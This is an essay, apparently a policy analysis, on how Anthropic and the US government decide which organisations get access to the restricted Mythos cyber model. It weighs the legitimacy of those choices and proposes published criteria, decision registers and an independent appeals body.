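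Anthropic also sells Mythos as a defence against the danger it warns about. Glasswing members pay for the model once their credits run out, and they will want it more if it seems more frightening. Independent British tests have confirmed that Mythos is dangerous, so the sales motive doesn't make the warning false. The motive is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement about later questions, such as when the danger has passed and how much a volunteer maintainer should pay.

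Singh adds that companies owe their main loyalty to their owners. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. But a patient harmed by a flaw that Anthropic knew about can't vote on those directors or sue to make them weigh profit and the public interest differently.

The hardest objection concerns the choice of whom to protect. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that this choice gives Anthropic geopolitical power, and considers whether promoting democratic resilience could guide it. The essay concludes that applying a reasonable principle like this would require decisions too political for any private company. Suppose the electoral commission of a country whose government jails its opponents applies for access. Admitting the commission might protect voters' records but also strengthen the government.

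The test Anthropic used, which counts the people an attack could affect, is also a political choice, although it looks more neutral. A company that runs the whole tax system of a country of five million people would score very low, even though an attack on it could bring down the state. Anthropic chose this test without asking any of the countries that the test disadvantages.

By choosing members, Anthropic also gives them power over everyone else, because a member that searches shared code learns where other organisations are weak. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* asks whether Project Glasswing ensures participants share the exploits they find instead of stockpiling or selling them. Anthropic's logs would help it check this, but it isn't publicly known to have reported any results.

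The Stimson Center argues that restricted releases and export controls concentrate control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and that a government can use safety reviews to punish a developer it dislikes. It also describes Anthropic's June release of Fable 5, which passed risky questions to a weaker model. Anthropic notified users of the switch unless its safeguards flagged suspected distillation, the training of another model on Fable's answers. Researchers objected to the undisclosed switches, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made them visible.

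Anthropic deserves credit for the quick correction. But the episode shows that a company that controls access can also quietly lower the quality of what it supplies, and the Stimson Center fears that less friendly companies will use the precedent. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. For the long term, it prefers spending on patching and stronger systems, partly because it expects a comparable open model within a year. That is sensible, given how many reported flaws remain unfixed. Its suggestion that restricting models diverts money from this work is less convincing, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and funded open-source security at the same time.

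### Withholding a model and allocating protection

With Glasswing, Anthropic was allocating protection as well as withholding a dangerous product. Supporters usually describe only the withholding, but at the launch Anthropic said it was giving defenders "a head start", which required giving them access before others. An example of two imaginary companies shows why allocating protection needs a different justification from withholding a product.

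Alder and Birch both sell patient-record software. Each supplies 200 hospitals, and their products have the same number of hidden flaws. Criminals attempt ten serious break-ins a month, five against each company's hospitals. If Anthropic withholds Mythos from both companies, nothing changes, and neither group of patients can complain that the other was given priority.

Now suppose Anthropic admits Alder and refuses Birch. Alder finds and fixes the flaws in its software. Say three of the five monthly attacks on its hospitals stop and the other two move to Birch's hospitals. The total falls from ten to seven, so the public as a whole is safer. But Birch's hospitals now face seven attacks a month instead of five, even though their software hasn't changed.

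Anthropic's defenders would reply that it didn't put the flaws in Birch's product, and that the criminals are responsible for the attacks. They could add that Birch may even gain, because Alder's repairs to any code they share protect both. These points are true, and the figures in the example are invented. If all of Alder's attackers gave up instead of switching to Birch, Birch's patients would be no worse off than before. But how often attackers switch targets is an empirical question, so Anthropic can't assume that the people it leaves out lose nothing.

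Birch's patients also can't claim Mythos merely because Anthropic could supply it. Buchanan and Keohane call this "duty dumping", assigning a duty to whoever happens to have the resources. But if Anthropic puts Birch's patients behind Alder's in the name of public safety, they can fairly expect it to have a reason connected with safety. Birch's poor account security would qualify, since a thief could take over its account and use Mythos to attack anyone, but Alder's importance as a business partner would not.

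Anthropic's choice of who gets access raises a question of legitimacy that a busy locksmith's choice of customers does not, although all sellers decide whom to serve. People the locksmith turns away can call another one, but in April Birch could not get a comparable model anywhere else. The locksmith turns people away for lack of time, whereas Anthropic deliberately limited the number it admitted for a public reason, so the public has some claim to judge whether its choices fit that reason. Birch's complaint gets weaker as other suppliers offer similar models.

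The distinction between refusing everyone and choosing among applicants isn't perfectly clean, because withholding a model from everyone also favours those who already have excellent security teams. Still, Anthropic needs only good evidence that the model is dangerous to justify refusing everyone. If it chooses between two equally careful applicants, it needs a reason that the loser's customers could in principle accept, and the right to refuse a sale doesn't provide one.

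### Does government approval help if the criteria are secret?

The US government influenced admissions before its June executive order. Anthropic wanted to add companies to Glasswing in the spring, but the White House refused, according to *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, which casts doubt on officials' legal authority to do so. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* dates the dispute to about 30 April and says Anthropic planned to expand from roughly 50 organisations to 120. If both are right, Anthropic controlled admissions alone for only about three weeks.

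An elected government can supply some of the consent that a company lacks. American voters chose the president and can vote his party out. But they can hold officials responsible for a decision only if they know roughly what the officials decided and why. Buchanan and Keohane say that accountability requires standards, information about whether people meet them, and someone able to penalize those who don't. If the framework is unpublished, voters can still penalize officials, but they don't know what the standards are or whether officials have met them.

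Foreigners can't even vote in US elections, and the hospitals that use Birch's software might be in Leeds or Nairobi. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to neglect people outside their borders. They give the World Bank as an example of an institution that was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A company that answers to the US government is in much the same position, since it has little accountability to the people abroad whom its decisions affect.

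Supporters of secrecy are right that officials can't reveal everything. Suppose the government tells Anthropic to refuse Birch because a foreign intelligence service secretly owns it. Publishing the evidence could expose an informant, so keeping it secret would be legitimate. But publishing the rule that companies under foreign intelligence control can't join would expose nobody. If the rule is secret too, outsiders can't tell this refusal from one that punished Birch's owner for criticising the president.

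Approval under secret criteria therefore gives the decision some public authority but leaves Birch's patients without a reason for it. It may leave them worse off, since they have to find out which of two bodies turned Birch away before they can challenge the refusal.

### Glasswing at three stages

The table applies Buchanan and Keohane's conditions to Glasswing and the programme that replaced it. The epistemic virtues take up two rows. "Summer" means the period from the White House's refusal at the end of April to the end of September. The verdicts are matters of judgement.

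| Condition | April | Summer | Since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Fails | Partly met, by one state | Partly met, by one state |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Comparative benefit | Probably passes | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| Integrity | Mixed | Fails | Too early to say |
| Information for outsiders | Fails | Fails | Partly met |
| Openness to challenge | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |

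In April, Anthropic did best on comparative benefit. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have given criminals access too, and keeping it from everyone would have left software flaws for someone else to find. Mozilla's 271 repairs suggest that early access did some good. Refusing access violated nobody's basic rights. But no democracy had agreed to the arrangement, although Britain had tested the model. Anthropic's record on integrity was mixed because its first confidentiality rules obstructed warnings that a project to secure critical software should encourage.

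Glasswing clearly failed to give outsiders the information they needed, because it didn't name most members, publish its security requirements or explain its choices. That makes it presumptively illegitimate unless the exception for emergencies applies. Defenders would say the exception applies because there was no alternative, an uncontrolled release could have been disastrous, and Anthropic had shown a willingness to change by proposing that an independent body might eventually take over. This is a good reply for the first few weeks. An emergency can explain why Anthropic chose its first partners quickly and privately, but not why it said so little about how it chose 150 more in June.

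The summer arrangement had more public authority but a weaker claim to legitimacy. Three days before the shutdown, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government for a small group of defenders (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The Commerce Department's directive then left defenders everywhere without the model for at least two weeks. Commerce later exempted some American defenders, which shows that a narrower order exempting known defenders was feasible. The comparative benefit is therefore doubtful.

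The failure of integrity was mainly the government's. It said its new framework gave it no power to preclear models, then announced its approval of Fable 5 within a month. When officials finished the framework in August, they still chose not to publish it. They might reply that they were using a separate law in response to an urgent warning, and that a new system always has a few bad weeks, but the warning was long past by August.

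Black describes the problem of "many hands", which affects arrangements like this one in general. When one body sets the rules and another enforces them, each can deny responsibility for the result. In the summer, it wasn't clear whether to judge Anthropic and the government separately or to hold both responsible for the whole. Judging them separately is fairer to Anthropic, which had to obey the directive, but then nobody would answer for the combined effect on a foreign hospital.

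The published tiers Anthropic introduced in October are an improvement because applicants can now read the rules and many more defenders can apply. The wider access fits Anthropic's stated aim of making all software more secure. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does worse on information because its rules for organisations still give much less detail. Integrity is hard to assess after two months because nobody outside Anthropic has figures on who applied and who got in.

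A company can publish rules without being accountable for following them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability from answerability, the duty only to explain. An explanation leads to accountability when it can bring about a correction or a penalty. The paper also notes that outside evaluators of AI companies can observe and warn but can't stop anything. By this measure, Anthropic isn't yet fully answerable because it doesn't commit to explaining refusals. Outsiders also can't make it reverse a refusal.

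Defenders would say that competition does this job, because a tester whom Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, and a company that treats applicants badly will lose customers. This argument is fair for ordinary security work, where suppliers increasingly compete, but much weaker for Specialized Access, the top tier, which has few suppliers and where the US government helps review every case. Competition also doesn't directly help the people at risk, since patients don't choose their hospital's software.

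In April, Birch could only lobby. In the summer, officials might have refused it even if Anthropic wanted to admit it, and Birch would probably never have known who refused. Now it can apply for Defense Access to check its own product and hope for an answer in two days. If it gets in, its hospitals no longer wait behind Alder's, and it matters much less who made the rules. Anthropic's right to decide is easiest to defend in the tiers that admit nearly every honest applicant and hardest in the top tier, where it still has to choose among them.

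## What public oversight would be enough?

Anthropic's choices are hardest to defend at the top tier, so oversight has to cover the decisions made there. Three things about any form of oversight matter to someone the company has refused: how much outsiders can see, whether it can change a decision, and whether it covers who gets access or only the model. By late 2026 outsiders had several ways to inspect models, but hardly any covered admissions, because their designers were mostly worried about what a model might do.

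### European and state powers

On paper, the European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any other information needed to check that it is obeying the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

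The public would see little of what the Commission learned, because officials have to protect trade secrets. But the Commission could probably ask some questions about admissions. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and if Anthropic counts restricted access as one way to do that, officials have a reason to ask how it vets customers and how many accounts have been stolen. They would find it harder to justify asking why Anthropic refused a particular software company.

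The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures all reduce access, though, and neither article lets the Commission order Anthropic to admit a European applicant. The Act also applies only to models on the EU market, so a developer might avoid an inspection by supplying nobody in Europe.

The Commission is not publicly known to have used either power on a restricted cyber model, though it could send a request without announcing it. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers took effect, but through talks that had already begun in May.

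Illinois and California have new laws on outside audits of AI developers. How much of the admissions process such an audit covers depends on its scope. If the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, and the plan treats customer vetting as a safeguard, the auditor could discover that the company had approved penetration testers without looking at their certificates. The auditor would have little reason to look for qualified firms that the company had wrongly refused. A state also can't make a federal agency explain its decisions, so a state audit wouldn't cover the government's role in the top tier.

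### The White House accord

At the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement that provides for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

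An external auditor could in principle read the admission files, and a board committee could ask why the company had refused an applicant, but neither would have to tell the applicant anything. The accord could still help inside the companies, since staff may keep refusal figures if a director asks for them every quarter. But the public would have only the companies' promise, and a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

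### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic went further than the accord by letting staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, work inside the company. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

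Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly.
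- **Third tier:** evaluators work much as employees do, with similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

The companies were reluctant to offer these terms. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the details a company considers its most valuable property may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk, a problem that no contract fully solves. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

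METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected among other things to the size and framing of a staff survey. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the developers in an earlier pilot had no right under their agreements with METR to approve the industry-wide publication. So outsiders can expect to learn about serious disagreements between METR and Anthropic, at least in outline.

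For a refused applicant, the weakness in METR's oversight is its limited access. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic hasn't publicly defined customer data in enough detail to settle whether an application counts, but the files that would reveal unfair treatment contain a lot of customer data. METR's first two published reviews of the August risk report, which appear in its list of updates, dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings and with automated research, neither of which has much to do with vetting customers.

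METR also has no power to stop anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank doesn't pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Six people might be plenty to check admissions, if Anthropic let them do only that.

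### The lawsuit over the government's framework

The US government's framework for covered models addresses who gets early access, but the public can't read it. In September, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more.

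On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to government records that no exemption covers. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the request (Protect Democracy, 2026).

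On 30 October the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it describes and links to the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

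The index gives the framework's length as seven pages and lists another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September. Bot Mutiny describes these as emails and one Commerce letter that identify to AI companies the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access". The first is dated the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic partly restored Mythos 5. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists it had received. If Bot Mutiny's description is accurate, companies proposed users and officials cleared them, which would fit both OpenAI's statement that it had only shared its partners' names and press reports that the government approved them.

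The government is withholding the framework itself partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. That reason needs more explanation, because an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone has asked for it, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but a judge may well ask what changed.

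Winning the case would let outsiders read the framework and perhaps learn how officials choose partners, but it would not get anyone admitted. FOIA covers only government records, so the reasons Anthropic keeps in its own files would remain private.

### What reformers propose

The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

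1. What makes a model covered? The government should publish the kinds of capability that count and the standard of evidence, while keeping test details secret. Export rules have long done this by publishing thresholds such as the key length of encryption.
2. How long can a review last? There should be a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
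3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. How can a developer challenge a decision? It should get written reasons and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public be told, and when? At a minimum, De Mooy wants annual figures on reviews and prompt notice of any restriction.

Her third question covers admissions. She counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them, which she called "industrial policy without accountability". But her design gives the right of appeal only to developers. If officials struck a water company off a developer's list, the company itself could not appeal, so the design needs to extend that right to applicants.

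Her rule that a model is released by default when the review period runs out also shouldn't apply to admissions. It makes sense for a model review, since the developer has its own safeguards and the government can still use other laws. But automatically approving an application for Specialized Access when the deadline passes could give attack tools to a firm that nobody had finished checking. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the application should automatically go to someone else for a decision.

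In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to verify that a company does what it claims. Independent experts would get access to confidential information, report in full to the company's leaders and publish a version without the secrets. Four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how far readers can trust the result. The first is the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more private material and looks at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

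The paper was written in January, before Glasswing existed, but its scheme would fit an access programme well. A second-level auditor could compare a sample of approvals and refusals with the published rules. Under the scheme, findings would also lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, a November audit of the Cyber Verification Program would need updating after 15 December, when stricter login rules apply.

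The auditors would need oversight too. The paper proposes rules to stop people moving directly between an auditor and a company it has audited. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain business from the plan. For public oversight, the main limitation is that an auditor reports on whether a system works as described, so a firm with a strong case would still need someone else to decide it.

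Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two records that come closest to what such a decision would need. Their governance map is a public list of who holds each important power in a company, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. Their decision register records who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor reads the whole record and the public reads a summary. The existence of a record must be disclosed even when its contents are classified.

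The register was designed for decisions such as whether to release a model. If it had also covered admissions, the grid operator with a three-month-old application would have been able to see whether Anthropic or a federal agency was holding it up. A company could publish a governance map and a register on its own, without a contract or a law. The paper acknowledges that the map also shows outsiders where to apply pressure. Three of its writers work on tools for this kind of decision review, so its view of the benefits may be somewhat optimistic.

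### A minimum design

None of these proposals alone would be enough for a refused applicant, but most of what one lacks appears in another. The table combines them into six parts, each serving a purpose the others can't.

| Part | What the public sees | What stays confidential | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Accepted evidence, deadlines and every ground for refusal, including the government's | Methods of detecting forgery and misuse | A decision by the developer and the agency |
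| Register of decisions | Tier, sector, region, dates, outcome, ground, and which body objected | The applicant's name and evidence, unless it agrees | A decision by the developer and the agency |
| Annual figures | Applications, refusals, waiting times, appeals and reversals | Counts so small that they would identify someone | A decision by the developer |
| Independent appeal | A summary of each ruling | The case file | A contract |
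| Public body able to overrule | Its orders, reasons and members | Classified evidence | A law |
| Protected secrets | The fact that evidence is secret, and why | The evidence itself, except from a cleared advocate and the reviewers | A contract for trade secrets, a law for classified ones |

The first three parts would let outsiders notice unfairness. Suppose the annual figures showed that Anthropic approved 80 per cent of 400 American applicants for Red Team Access but only 50 per cent of 100 applicants from elsewhere. The gap would give an auditor a good reason to read 20 of the foreign refusals, though it wouldn't prove bias, because the foreign firms might have sent weaker evidence. The most useful figure might be the number of refusals reversed after a challenge, since Rosenbacke and colleagues regard decisions changed by a challenge as the best sign that control is real.

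Oversight should be as light as the risk allows. Defense Access may attract many thousands of individuals, and reporting totals and offering a second review by a different employee would probably be enough for them. The register and the outside appeal should cover Red Team Access, Specialized Access and their equivalents at OpenAI.

The public body is the most controversial part, because it could order a private company to supply a dangerous model to somebody the company had refused, so its power should be limited. A developer could always withhold a model from everyone, and the body couldn't make it create a tier. But once the developer offers a tier and says it is choosing users to protect public safety, the body could check whether a refusal followed the published criteria, and order admission if it didn't. The developer could still suspend any user it caught misusing the model, subject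 to the appeal already suggested for removals.

The same body should be able to set aside an objection from a federal agency. Otherwise, the agency could block anyone it chose, even if Anthropic followed the design perfectly. The body should also review a random sample of approvals, because applicants who are admitted have no reason to appeal. A sample is probably the only way to discover, for example, that a vendor got Specialized Access through a friend at the company.

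### One refused applicant

Suppose the design is in force and, on 1 March 2027, a twelve-person company in Lisbon that tests the control systems of waterworks applies for Specialized Access. The register then lists a pending top-tier application from the water sector in Europe. The published deadline for a decision is 30 days.

On 29 March the company gets a refusal that states two grounds. Anthropic found that a former contractor could still log in to the company's systems. A US agency also objected that a foreign intelligence service had influence over the company, and classified the evidence. The company closes the contractor's account the same afternoon, and Anthropic withdraws the first ground. The second would also disqualify the company from the lower tiers, so it works with public models for now. Under current practice, the company might get a refusal without reasons and reapply after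 seven days without fixing either problem.

The company appeals on 5 April. It can't see the intelligence, but an advocate with a security clearance can. The advocate argues the company's side in a closed hearing, as special advocates already do in some national security cases in British courts and tribunals. The advocate learns that the agency suspects an early investor and, without naming the investor, asks the company for a complete history of its shareholders. The records show that the investor sold its stake in 2024.

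On 19 April the reviewer finds that the agency's information is out of date and rules for the company. The agency disagrees, so the case goes to the public body, which has another two weeks to decide. On 3 May it orders Anthropic to admit the company, but with ten users instead of the usual 25, and requires the company to report any change of ownership. The register now lists the refusal, the ground for it, the body that objected and the reversal.

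That took nine weeks, which is a long time if defenders' head start lasts 8 to 14 months, but it is better than waiting indefinitely without knowing which body to ask. The secrecy isn't perfect either. A company asked for its list of shareholders can guess what the problem is, though it can't learn how the agency found out.

If the investor had still owned its stake, the body would probably have upheld the refusal. The company would still have known that somebody independent had read the evidence, and it could have decided whether to buy the investor out and apply again.

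### Would it cost too much or take too long?

The appeals should take little staff time. If the two upper tiers received 2,000 applications a year and refused one in five, 400 applicants could appeal. If a quarter of them did, and each case took a reviewer two working days, the total would be 200 days, or roughly one full-time job. Cases with classified evidence would take much longer, but even five times the work would need only about five full-time reviewers. These figures are guesses, and the companies could replace them by publishing how many applications they refuse.

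Smaller developers have a stronger complaint. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest laboratories absorb most easily. A shared appeals body, funded by all developers in proportion to their revenue, would reduce this problem and prevent any one company from choosing and paying its own judge.

Delay matters most in an emergency, so the design would let a developer restrict a model overnight, as Anthropic did in April, and admit its first partners before any appeals body had met. A new programme might then have 90 days to publish its criteria and start its register. Appeals wouldn't delay access for anyone already approved.

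Reviewers could also become too cautious, which is a less obvious danger. If an approved firm attacks a hospital, journalists will want to know who let it in, but few will ask about a good firm that reviewers turned away. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. Publishing reversal rates would also help, because it would make wrongful refusals visible.

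### Would secrets leak, or politics take over?

METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. An appeals body should expect similar attacks. But its files would be much less dangerous than METR's or a Glasswing member's, because deciding whether a firm qualifies rarely requires a list of unfixed flaws and never requires access to the model. The reviewers could refuse unredacted test reports, since Anthropic's rules for applicants already allow redaction.

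The risk of political abuse is the hardest objection to meet. A body that can overrule Anthropic could force it to admit a president's friends or punish a company he dislikes. Protect Democracy argues that the current administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that easy to believe. Fixed terms for the body's members would help, but the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

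Limits on the body's power would offer more protection than job security for its members. It could act only on an appeal or a sampled file, so it couldn't add a company to the list on its own initiative. It could apply only the published criteria and would have to publish its reasons, which a court could review. For a foreign applicant, one panel member could come from an allied country, which would make it harder to refuse European firms as a bargaining tactic in a trade dispute.

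A determined administration could still get around these protections, but it wouldn't need the new body to do so. Officials can already email a developer and press it to drop a partner, without giving the partner a reason or disclosing their involvement. If Congress won't create a body with these protections, Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies can still publish their criteria, registers and annual figures. Publishing them would give nobody new power over admissions.
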